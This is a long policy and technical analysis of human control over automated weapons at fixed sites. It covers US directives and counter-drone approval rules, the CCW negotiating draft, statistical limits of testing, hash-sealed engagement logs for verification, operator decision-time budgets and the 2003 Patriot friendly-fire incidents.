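On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. In early December there was still no public sign of a new version. The department may have revised the directive without publishing it, but the latest public text is the 2023 version, with the static-defence exemption unchanged.

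The memorandum indicates what the president wants from the revision, though it does not mention the exemption. Agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its results and correct it as needed. Supervised fire could meet that definition, which does not include human approval of each shot.

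Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If this applies to an AI-equipped sentry gun, the manufacturer could not keep a remote lock on automatic fire. The military would have to control the lock and take responsibility for it.

The Council on Foreign Relations introduces *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, by noting that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than external regulators. The memorandum is less specific about weapons than this suggests. Its accountability clause makes commanders answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but it does not address mistaken engagements,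 so the directive and the law of war must still cover them.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to warn that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would limit the danger if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. For fixed weapons, the definitions deserve as much attention as the review procedure. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than starting again. Even a small change to a definition could change which weapons are exempt. For example, if "operator-supervised" came to include an operator who is on call, the exemption would cover guns that nobody is watching, even though its own wording had not changed.

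### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

While the revision was pending, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that changed how quickly officials must approve counter-drone defences at US bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic assets (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo affects guns and turrets at fixed sites as well as jammers and mobile equipment.

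*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reproduces the department's announcement of the main changes. Lawyers should generally finish a required review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials may give interim or conditional approval where tests support a low or manageable risk. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

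Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone hub. The correction mostly concerned lawyers. It removed references to a deputy general counsel, including a line about that lawyer's office helping to coordinate a fielding review, and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

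The announcement mentions no change to Directive 3000.09. Drones are materiel, so a supervised gun that protects a staffed base from a drone attack was already exempt from the senior review. Legal and safety reviews are among the main checks left for such a gun, and the memo speeds up both. Ten days may be enough for the legal review of a gun that another service has already examined, but it is short for a new turret whose software distinguishes drones from birds and light aircraft. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need. They can avoid being rushed by defining that information strictly and including test results for the site's surroundings.

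The reporting duty also encourages approval, because an official who refuses must justify the decision to the task force, while the announcement describes no similar duty for one who approves. Hegseth's reason is that delay leaves people exposed to drones, which is a real danger. Requiring a short written reason for approvals too would add little delay and give investigators a record.

The exemption may not cover every use of a counter-drone gun in the United States. It applies to intercepting attacks, whereas many drone incursions over US bases have raised fears of spying. A drone that hovers and films is not obviously attacking anyone, and if it stays for an hour, a human has time to approve the shot. Automatic fire at such a drone would arguably need a senior review.

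Approval to own a weapon is also separate from authority to fire it. According to the department's announcement, the memo does not change the rules on operational use. Guidance from December 2025, summarised in the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace against drones. The base commander may therefore decide when to fire a gun that purchasing officials approved, in modes that service lawyers reviewed.

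### The CCW draft of December 2025

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The closest is the *Rolling text*, a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS dated 18 December 2025. Consensus on its wording was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

The draft covers a weapon even if a human has set the parameters of its targets, and even if it destroys only objects. An anti-rocket gun that fires by itself would therefore count, although the group kept open the possibility of excluding some types of system later. The draft's main provisions differ in how firmly they bind:

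| Subject | Provision | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful weapons | No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law | "Prohibited" |
| Unforeseeable effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | "Prohibited" |
| Scale | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "Should" |
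| Place | A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | "Should" |
| Stopping | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | "Should" |
| Learning | No significant change to mission parameters by the system without a human | "Should" |
| Legal review | Review before use and after significant modifications, in addition to existing duties | "Should" |
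| Accountability | Individual accountability within a responsible human chain of command | "Must" |
| Incidents | Effective internal investigation and reporting of possible violations | "Must" |

The most strongly worded provisions mostly restate duties that states already have. Those that would give commanders new guidance, such as how to limit duration or the number of engagements, are recommendations, although they are also the provisions an inspector could check most easily.

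The depot's supervised mode would fit this draft well, because it has a limit of each kind and the operator can stop it at once. A border gun left in automatic fire for months would satisfy the perimeter provision but probably not the one on duration. It might also fail the provision on targets, because the draft says "military objects" where lawyers usually write "military objectives", a term that includes enemy soldiers. If the negotiators chose "objects" deliberately, the draft recommends against automatic fire at people. A government with such a gun would presumably argue that the wording was just imprecise.

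Under the draft, states "must" have a way to investigate and report possible violations, but they do not have to publish the findings or admit inspectors. They would share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. The draft has no equivalent to the duties of transparency and verification that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose.

### The September report and the November conference

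The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to press accounts, US and Russian diplomats had references to predictability, reliability, ethical considerations and human review of targets removed in a closed session. The December draft contained clear counterparts to the last two. It provided that states should give due regard to ethics and that a human should assess legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The draft did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability", but its rule that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects is close to a predictability requirement.

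If the accounts are right, the loss of human review matters most for sentry guns. A person's outline on a thermal camera, unlike a rocket's path, is not good evidence of a target, so someone has to make the legal assessment. The accounts do not list the limits on duration, area or number of engagements among the deletions, which is weak evidence that those limits survived. The adopted report, not the December draft, is the source to rely on for any particular clause.

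Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It called on the CCW's Review Conference in November to begin negotiations.

On 21 November, the conference's members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, the legal news service Jurist reported. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers among the 128 members was enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.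 Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

### Whether existing law is enough

Austria, Brazil and five other states led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. According to Jurist, they argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Those laws require commanders to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to take precautions, but they do not specify how long a gun may fire by itself or whether anyone must be able to stop it. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021, it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricting the rest. Under that proposal, the base could keep its anti-rocket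 gun, with limits, but could not let it fire by itself at people.

Russia holds that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. It also sees benefits that a ban might prevent. The White House memorandum presents AI as a way to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". On this view, a commander already breaks the law by leaving an indiscriminate gun running among farmers, whatever technology it uses, and detailed new rules could obstruct weapons that protect people.

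The argument that existing law is sufficient is strong for air defence. A gun that fires only at fast objects inside surveyed zones can meet the ordinary rules, and a state that buys one has its own reasons to avoid hitting aircraft. The argument is weaker for guns that fire at people. Existing law clearly forbids attacking a civilian, such as a shepherd, but whether it also forbids leaving the gun on automatic depends on who the commander could reasonably assume would enter the area. The army that placed the gun makes that assumption, and its own lawyers review it. A rule that a human must approve every shot at a person would avoid much of this dispute, because an inspector could check the log for each approval.

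Such a rule may not bind the most important users. States that want a ban could negotiate one without the CCW's consensus rule, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty. A protocol that both accept would cover more weapons, but it would do little to restrain them if its limits on time, area and engagements were still phrased as recommendations.

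## Verifying the modes by tests and records

A mode specification and an approval set out how a weapon should behave. An army can check whether it does by testing it before deployment and recording each engagement afterwards. States in the CCW talks have considered asking for both. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports provisions in that summer's draft on testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and on making a weapon's operation predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Diplomats reportedly cut the references to predictability and reliability in September. Even if the provisions on testing and traceability survived, each army would have to decide what to test, how often, and what to record.

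### Testing the lock, the switches and the failures

The depot's tower gun has four modes and 12 possible changes from one mode to another. Testers can unload the gun and wire a lamp into the firing circuit that lights whenever the gun would have fired. They then spend most of their time trying to make the lamp light when the gun should not fire.

To test the firing lock, one tester walks towards the gun in "watch only" mode while another holds down the approve button. In human-approved fire, the operator approves a shot at one person, who ducks behind a wall as a second person steps out. If the lamp lights for the second person, the approval covered a direction or a period instead of a target. In supervised fire, the operator should press stop at several points in the five-second wait, including the last few tenths of a second, because a stop command that takes half a second to reach the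 gun will fail only if sent near the end.

Testers attempt all 12 mode switches as the operator, then as the shift leader and then as the depot commander, for a total of 36 attempts. If senior people may do whatever junior ones may, the gun should reject 13 of these attempts. A manufacturer's demonstration could easily cover only the 23 that should be allowed.

To test failures, testers cut the power, the data cable and the camera in every mode, then restore them in different orders. After each restart, they should check the clock, the engagement count and the target list. A slow link can be more dangerous than a cut one because the gun may not detect any loss of contact. If the operator's commands arrive three seconds late, the operator has only two seconds of a five-second veto period in which to act.

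Target recognition must be tested in the site's own weather and traffic. The cheapest method is to leave the gun in "watch only" for several weeks and record everything it would have engaged. Someone then has to label the sheep, cyclists and soldiers in the recordings. Real intruders will be rare, so testers must stage intrusions, with people crawling as well as walking, and also send out harmless people carrying rakes and umbrellas. A trial in January gives little evidence of how the system will perform in August, when crops hide people up to the shoulders.

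DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live operational testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" because of limits imposed by range safety, security, cost and logistics. It proposes to fill the gap with simulations, which need to be checked against physical results.

### What a clean test proves

If testers present the gun with 300 people and vehicles that it should leave alone and it selects none of them, its true rate of wrong engagements could still be about 1%.

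If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. For a rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A gun that wrongly engages one harmless person in 100 would pass this test without an error about one time in 20. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cut-off, so after 300 error-free trials they report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For *n* error-free trials, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

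Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many people pass within range. If 40 farmers a week pass within range of a gun that fires by itself, a 1% error rate means a wrong shot about every two and a half weeks. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without an error. If the gun makes a single error in the 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes independent trials, which field tests rarely provide. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 walks on each of ten nights, and the gun's errors depend almost entirely on the weather. The test is then closer to ten trials than to 300, and by the exact formula the error rate could be as high as 26%. An inspector reading a test report should check how many different nights, seasons, people and routes it covers before looking at the total number of trials.

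### Ten false alarms for each real one

An owner can misjudge a classifier even when testers have measured its accuracy correctly. Suppose 2,000 moving objects cross the gun's field of view in a night, two of them intruders, and the classifier is right 99% of the time about intruders and 99% of the time about everything else.

- It raises an alarm for 99% of the two intruders, which averages 1.98 real alarms a night.
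- It also raises an alarm for 1% of the other 1,998 objects, which averages 19.98 false ones.
- Real alarms are therefore 1.98 out of 21.96, or about 9%.

In human-approved fire, the operator has to reject about 20 false alarms a night and approve fire on two intruders. In unsupervised fire, the gun would shoot at ten wrong targets for every intruder.

The manufacturer could still truthfully report that 99% of alarms in its own tests were real. On a test range with 500 intruders and 500 other objects, the same classifier produces 495 real alarms and five false ones. A smaller share of alarms is real at the depot because only one object in 1,000 there is an intruder, compared with half on the range. A buyer therefore needs separate figures for missed intruders and false alarms, plus a count of what moves past the site.

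For 99% of the depot's alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 300,000 trials without a false alarm, or 150 nights at 2,000 objects a night. Even then, the result would be doubtful if most of the objects were sheep from the same flock. An army is therefore unlikely to prove by testing alone that a gun can safely fire at people on its own where people live. The requirement is far easier to meet for a gun that fires only at mortar bombs.

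### Retesting after a software change

Any update can invalidate these results. The lamp tests are simple enough to repeat in full each time. To check recognition, testers can replay recorded footage from the site through the old and new versions and examine every object for which the results differ. The footage must not come from the new version's training data, because the gun will score well on scenes it was trained on.

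The Patriot air defence system shows how retesting can be cut back under pressure. Between late 2009 and July 2010, the US Army tested the PDB-6.5 software build with soldiers. It held four combined flight tests instead of the seven planned in 2004, and DOT&E approved the departures from the plan because the software had changed less than expected. But the amount of new code is a poor guide to how differently a weapon will behave, since altering one threshold can change which aircraft it fires at. In ground tests of the same build in late 2008, Patriot had misclassified targets, engaged some it should not have and failed to engage others, according to *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, an official test report for 2009. In a later exercise with the build, the Army could not test 18 of 102 critical tasks for lack of time and money.

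Identification of friendly aircraft was especially hard to test. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's use in the 2003 Iraq war, found that the systems marking coalition aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly", SpaceNews reported. The systems had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had corrected the problem. In 2008, the Army could not test Patriot's newest friend-or-foe equipment because the Federal Aviation Administration had a safety concern about some of its transmissions. The Army resolved the concern by disabling that capability. After the 2010 test, DOT&E recommended that the Army upgrade its Patriot simulators to model friend-or-foe systems and jamming.

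Retests also need crews. A later build, PDB-8, performed as well as its predecessor or better in Army testing that finished in November 2017. But DOT&E found new problems in how operators and equipment worked together, as well as long-standing shortfalls in training. Testers could have missed both if they had tested the software without soldiers at the consoles.

### What the Pentagon's testers publish

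The newest public test result for an air defence system intended for fixed sites rests on little evidence. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* covers a missile launcher that trucks deliver and leave in place. Soldiers tested a platoon's equipment in New Mexico from July to November 2024. The Army had planned to simulate many engagements, but nobody had accredited the missile simulation for this purpose, and it failed to simulate a missile's flight in most of them. DOT&E discarded those results and judged the system's effectiveness from two live missile flight tests, both of which differed from the approved plan. The Army cancelled another flight test that would have involved several targets at once.

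Even if both missiles had worked perfectly, two trials would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 78%. The office therefore concludes only that soldiers could defeat some of the intended threats. It also reports frequent communications faults between the launcher and the operations centre, which a mode specification needs to cover. The published account does not cover operating modes. The Army had not settled the final configuration, so the platoon that soldiers tested may differ from the one it fields. It sent prototypes to South Korea in the 2025 fiscal year, before the full operational test.

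Much of the rest is classified. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* records that the office issued only a classified assessment of this new air defence radar in April 2025 and planned another classified report before the radar goes to Guam. In 2024, DOT&E referred readers to a classified report from the previous year on the command system that links such radars to launchers. The Army programmes in the latest annual report, dated March 2026, include no fixed gun turret.

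Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, because an enemy could exploit a list of the missiles that a battery fails to stop, or the knowledge that a gun switches itself off when it loses power. But publishing that a gun blocked all 13 forbidden mode changes would help an attacker very little, and would give outsiders some evidence about human control.

The office now has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to four, then five. A letter of 12 August, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same audit but gives a higher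 starting figure of 126. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programmes than they could handle, some outside their expertise. These officials feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, and that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some testing. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route in February 2026. A counter-drone turret that the Pentagon buys quickly could well be among those the office does not oversee. The Pentagon says the cuts save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

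On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". According to POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, federal law requires an unclassified annual report to Congress, and another statute requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. The removal therefore appears to be illegal, although anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the site on 17 August. POGO has put copies on its own site, which is now the easiest place to look for a particular report. Only people with a government identity card can open the current list of programmes under oversight, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the office is overseeing a given turret.

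### What a log needs

Tests cover only the particular weapon tested. To establish who decided to fire in a particular engagement, an investigator needs a log made at the time.

| Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Mode, and who last changed it and when | Whether the gun needed approval to fire |
| Identity of the operator and the responsible commander | Whom to question |
| Camera picture and alerts on the console | What the operator could have known |
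| Times of detection, alert, approval and shot | Whether approval came first, and how long the operator looked |
| Software version, target list and sector limits | Whether this was the configuration that testers and lawyers had examined |
| Rejected and aborted engagements | Whether the operator ever refuses |
| Restarts, lost links and gaps in recording | Whether the log is complete |

Suppose the depot's gun kills someone at night. The console displayed the alert at 02:14:07.3, the operator approved at 02:14:11.9, and the gun fired at 02:14:12.2. The operator had 4.6 seconds to look at the picture, and the investigator can watch a recording of them. If the approval had come at 02:14:07.6, the operator would have had only 0.3 seconds, which is hardly long enough to see a picture, let alone judge it.

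An approval time of 02:14:12.4, after the shot, could mean that the gun fired by itself, or that the clocks in the gun and the console differ by a fifth of a second or more. Both clocks should take their time from the same source, and the log should record when they last synchronized.

Under supervised fire, the operator doesn't approve each engagement, so the records can look identical to those of unsupervised fire unless they also show whether the operator had a chance to intervene. The log can record who was signed in, when someone last tested the stop control, whether the alert stayed on the screen for the full five seconds, and whether the operator answered occasional prompts during the shift.

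### Sealing a log with a hash

The army keeps the log and has a motive to alter it after a bad shot. During a war, it also has a fair reason not to hand over its camera footage right away. A cryptographic hash lets the army keep the footage private for now and prove later that it has not changed the file.

A hash is a short code that a public formula computes from a file. With the common formula SHA-256, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello", which differs by a single bit in a computer's memory, begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its code or find another file with the same code.

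For the depot's gun, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Immediately after an engagement, the system closes the record and adds a long random number to it.
2. It computes the hash and sends it, with the time, to an outside body. The record itself stays with the army.
3. The outside body stores the hash. It learns that an engagement took place and when, but nothing about the target or the footage.
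4. Eight months later, a family alleges that the gun killed a shepherd without anyone's approval. An inspector asks for the record.
5. The inspector computes the hash of the file that the army hands over and compares it with the stored one.
6. If they match, the file is the one that existed on the night. If they differ, someone has altered or replaced it.

The random number prevents anyone holding a record's hash from guessing the record's contents. If a record contained only a time and the word "approved", they could try every likely combination until one matched. To expose deletions, the system can number the records and include each one's hash in the next, so that removing an entry breaks the chain.

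Researchers can now construct two different files with the same hash under the older formulas MD5 and SHA-1. An army with that ability could prepare an accurate record and a false, more favorable one, deposit their common hash, and decide later which to show inspectors. The rules should therefore allow inspectors to require a new formula when an old one becomes less secure.

### A treaty that inspectors check through records

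In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using such records to verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a ban is hard to verify, they note, because the same weapon can fire under human control or by itself. They would require an accountable human to select each target and decide on each attack. The only exception is for supervised defences of inhabited places or vehicles against threats too fast for people to counter, and it never covers firing at humans. Even an exempt weapon should wait for a human decision as long as safety allows.

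The scheme uses two recording devices, one at the operator's console and one on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call each a "glass box", as opposed to a black one, because its hardware and software would be open to everyone. An engagement would run like this:

1. The commander and operator identify themselves with codes, possibly held in physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video view that includes the operator's hands on the controls.
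3. When the operator gives the order to fire, the console's glass box stores a hash of this record and the time.
4. The weapon's glass box detects the shot, if possible with its own sensor, and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data.
5. The console sends its hash and time stamp over the normal data link to the weapon's box, which stores them too.

The recorded time of the order to fire must be earlier than that of the shot. The console's code in the weapon's box is evidence that the console and weapon were connected. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, download the codes and check that the boxes work. If they later suspect that a weapon fired by itself, they ask the state for the full record of that engagement.

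Altmann (2024) suggests in *Verification Is Possible* that inspectors could choose engagements at random as well as on suspicion, for example when a reaction was too fast for a human. They would wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much longer than a year. Altmann expects little extra cost, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks.

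Fixed weapons suit the scheme in some ways, because inspectors know where the gun is, a cable can connect its two boxes, and the recorder doesn't have to be recovered from a crash, as a drone's might. But many fixed weapons are automatic air defences that the ban would exempt. Gubrud and Altmann wanted records for those too, to show that an accountable operator was in control, and Altmann still lists including them as a matter for further research. Their records would have to contain the evidence of supervision described above in place of the order to fire.

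### A mode can change in seconds

Gubrud and Altmann concede that turning a remotely fired weapon into an autonomous one may take no more than a software switch, and that inspectors can almost never verify that no such option exists. Altmann adds that an army could load a different version soon after an inspection. The records are meant to avoid this problem by checking how a weapon was used instead of what it can do. But an army could still keep an automatic mode in reserve for years, and inspectors could catch it only after the gun had fired.

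In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to hide. They also rely on routine inspections and national intelligence, which should reveal anything large enough to be a strategic threat. These arguments are more convincing for swarms of aircraft than for sentry guns. At least one manufacturer designed its sentry gun to fire by itself before adding human approval, so a buyer may not need to develop anything. A single border gun on the wrong setting is also too small to be a strategic threat, even though it endangers the people in front of it.

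Recent work on military AI is pessimistic about inspecting the software directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors use physical measurements that any trained expert can check. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by physical differences in their warheads. There is no comparable measurement for AI, and methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network are not yet good enough to settle a dispute.

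The wired approve button suggested for the depot partly solves the verification problem. An inspector can test its circuit with a meter and seal the cabinet, regardless of what the software contains. The test and seal give evidence of the gun's configuration between inspections, which the engagement records cannot. This works only if the gun has no automatic mode or a sealed switch controls the bypass.

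### Forged and missing records

A hash protects a record only from the moment the system computes the hash. An army could program the console to generate approvals that no human gave, or fire the gun from a second console that inspectors have never seen. Faking video of an operator's hands would have taken some effort in 2013, but generative AI has since made it easy.

The two glass boxes make forgery harder but not impossible. A shot from a hidden console would leave an entry in the weapon's box with no matching order. A false approval would have to be prepared before the shot, and its invented picture would have to match the weapon's data and anything witnesses filmed. Inspectors at a fixed site can also compare ammunition deliveries with the number of rounds in the records. None of these checks would expose a real operator who approves everything without looking. The time between alert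 and approval, measured over many engagements, is better evidence of that.

Cryptographers are working on proofs that a particular AI model produced a particular output, which could show that the approved classifier was running when the gun selected its target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which such a proof took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for every camera frame but acceptable in an inquiry into a single shot, and a gun's classifier would normally be much smaller than that model. The proof would cover only the classifier, not anything else that can close the firing circuit.

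### Whether states would open the records

The scheme depends on states accepting inspections and eventually handing over footage. Gubrud and Altmann assume they would if the information stays strictly limited, because a state with good records can refute false accusations and encourage others to comply. Stolen hashes would reveal no useful intelligence. Altmann regards a lack of political will as the main obstacle, ahead of technology or money.

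*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of another, but the same work notes that none has ever taken place. A right to demand records may also go unused when a demand would offend an ally or prompt a demand in return. Random selection, which Altmann proposes, avoids that problem because no government has to accuse another. A treaty could also specify that a missing record counts against the state that should have kept it, because an army with something to hide would otherwise do better to lose the record than to alter it.

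Armies could deposit the hashes without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them as a confidence-building measure. A government could also deposit them with its own auditors, a parliamentary committee or a military court. That body would need the power to demand the full record, since a hash alone proves only that a file once existed.

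## Supervising the weapon in operation

To control the weapon, an operator needs enough time, enough information about what is in front of the gun, the skill to doubt the machine, and the authority to stop it. If any of these is missing, the operator's approval is a formality. A log showing that the operator looked at a picture for 4.6 seconds before approving a shot does not prove that the operator was in control. Before buying the gun, an army can calculate how much time the operator will have. The other three conditions are harder to measure. In the best-documented accident, the crew had time but too little information.

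### The time budget

Suppose a gun and its sensors both have a range of 1,500 metres. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses that distance in 30 seconds. If the computer takes 4 seconds to form a steady track and the bullets take 2 seconds to arrive, the operator has 24 seconds to decide. A jet drone flying at 160 metres a second crosses the same distance in 9.4 seconds, which leaves the operator 3.4 seconds.

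The same sum works for any target. Divide the distance at which the sensors pick it up by its speed, then subtract six seconds.

| Target | Distance at detection | Speed | Time to arrive | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 1,500 m | 50 m/s | 30 s | 24 s |
| Jet drone | 1,500 m | 160 m/s | 9.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Jet drone, longer-range radar | 5,000 m | 160 m/s | 31 s | 25 s |
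| Person walking to a fence | 300 m | 1.5 m/s | 200 s | 194 s |
| Person running to a fence | 300 m | 4 m/s | 75 s | 69 s |
| Person running from nearby cover | 30 m | 4 m/s | 7.5 s | 1.5 s |

The 3.4 seconds for the jet drone include noticing the alert and pressing the button. If those take 1.5 seconds, the operator has about two seconds to look. That may be enough to recognise what a clear picture shows, but not to check a list of expected flights. The depot's five-second veto would be too long. With 4 seconds of tracking, 5 of waiting and 2 of flight, the bullets would arrive 1.6 seconds after the drone.

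These figures assume that the first burst hits. If the army wants to allow another 3 seconds for a second burst, the operator has only 0.4 seconds to approve fire on the jet drone, which is too short to be realistic. The figures also assume that hitting the drone at the last moment is acceptable. If the drone has to come down at least 300 metres away, the operator has about 20 seconds for the propeller drone and 3 for the jet drone, even though bullets fired at close range arrive sooner.

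The longer-range radar gives the operator more time against a jet drone than the basic sensors give against a propeller drone. Turrets in Ukraine have reportedly shot down jet drones, so they do face these faster targets, but a buyer should ask about sensor range before accepting that a human is too slow. Hills and buildings can still hide a low-flying drone until it is close. A stronger radar on the gun will not solve this, but a sensor placed further out may help.

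As with the South Korean sentry gun, the need for speed does not justify automatic fire at people in the open. With the walker, the operator has more than three minutes to switch on a floodlight, call out a warning, telephone the guardroom and watch how the person reacts. The runner who breaks from nearby cover leaves too little time for this, but the site's owner can cut back the cover or move the fence, and climbing the fence also slows the runner.

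### One operator and several guns

The budget also holds only if the operator has nothing else to do. Suppose one operator watches four guns and needs eight seconds for each decision. If a propeller drone approaches each gun at the same moment, the operator decides on the third drone at 24 seconds, just in time, and on the fourth at 32 seconds, too late.

The effect of overloading the operator depends on the operating mode. Under human-approved fire, the fourth drone gets through. Under supervised fire with a five-second veto, all four guns fire before the operator has finished checking the first picture.

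Average workload is a poor guide to staffing because alarms can overlap. The classifier in the earlier example raised about 22 alarms a night, 20 of them false. Ten guns using it would raise 220. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, the operator is busy for only 110 minutes of a ten-hour night. But if the alarms come at random, nearly one in five arrives while the operator is checking another. A 30-second wait is acceptable for a person approaching on foot, but too long for a drone that leaves 24 seconds for a decision.

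A storm or a flock of sheep can trigger alarms at several guns at once, and an attacker may do so on purpose. The depot could measure its limit by staging simultaneous alerts and counting how many the operator resolves before the deadline. It could then allow supervised fire on no more than that number of guns and set the others to wait for a human before firing.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

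The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in the first days of the Iraq war had about a minute to decide, more than twice as long as the operator facing the propeller drone. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal, got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

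The crew had followed the rules of engagement. The inquiry found faults almost everywhere else:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. The inquiry thought that it should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
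- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture.
- Training had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

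The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without direct contact with its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. This report classes the engagement as human-approved fire. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The summary does not give the battery's operating mode. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a battery in automatic mode whose computer fired without a separate order after the commander ordered the launchers made ready. If that account is right, the order to prepare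 the launchers also allowed the system to fire.

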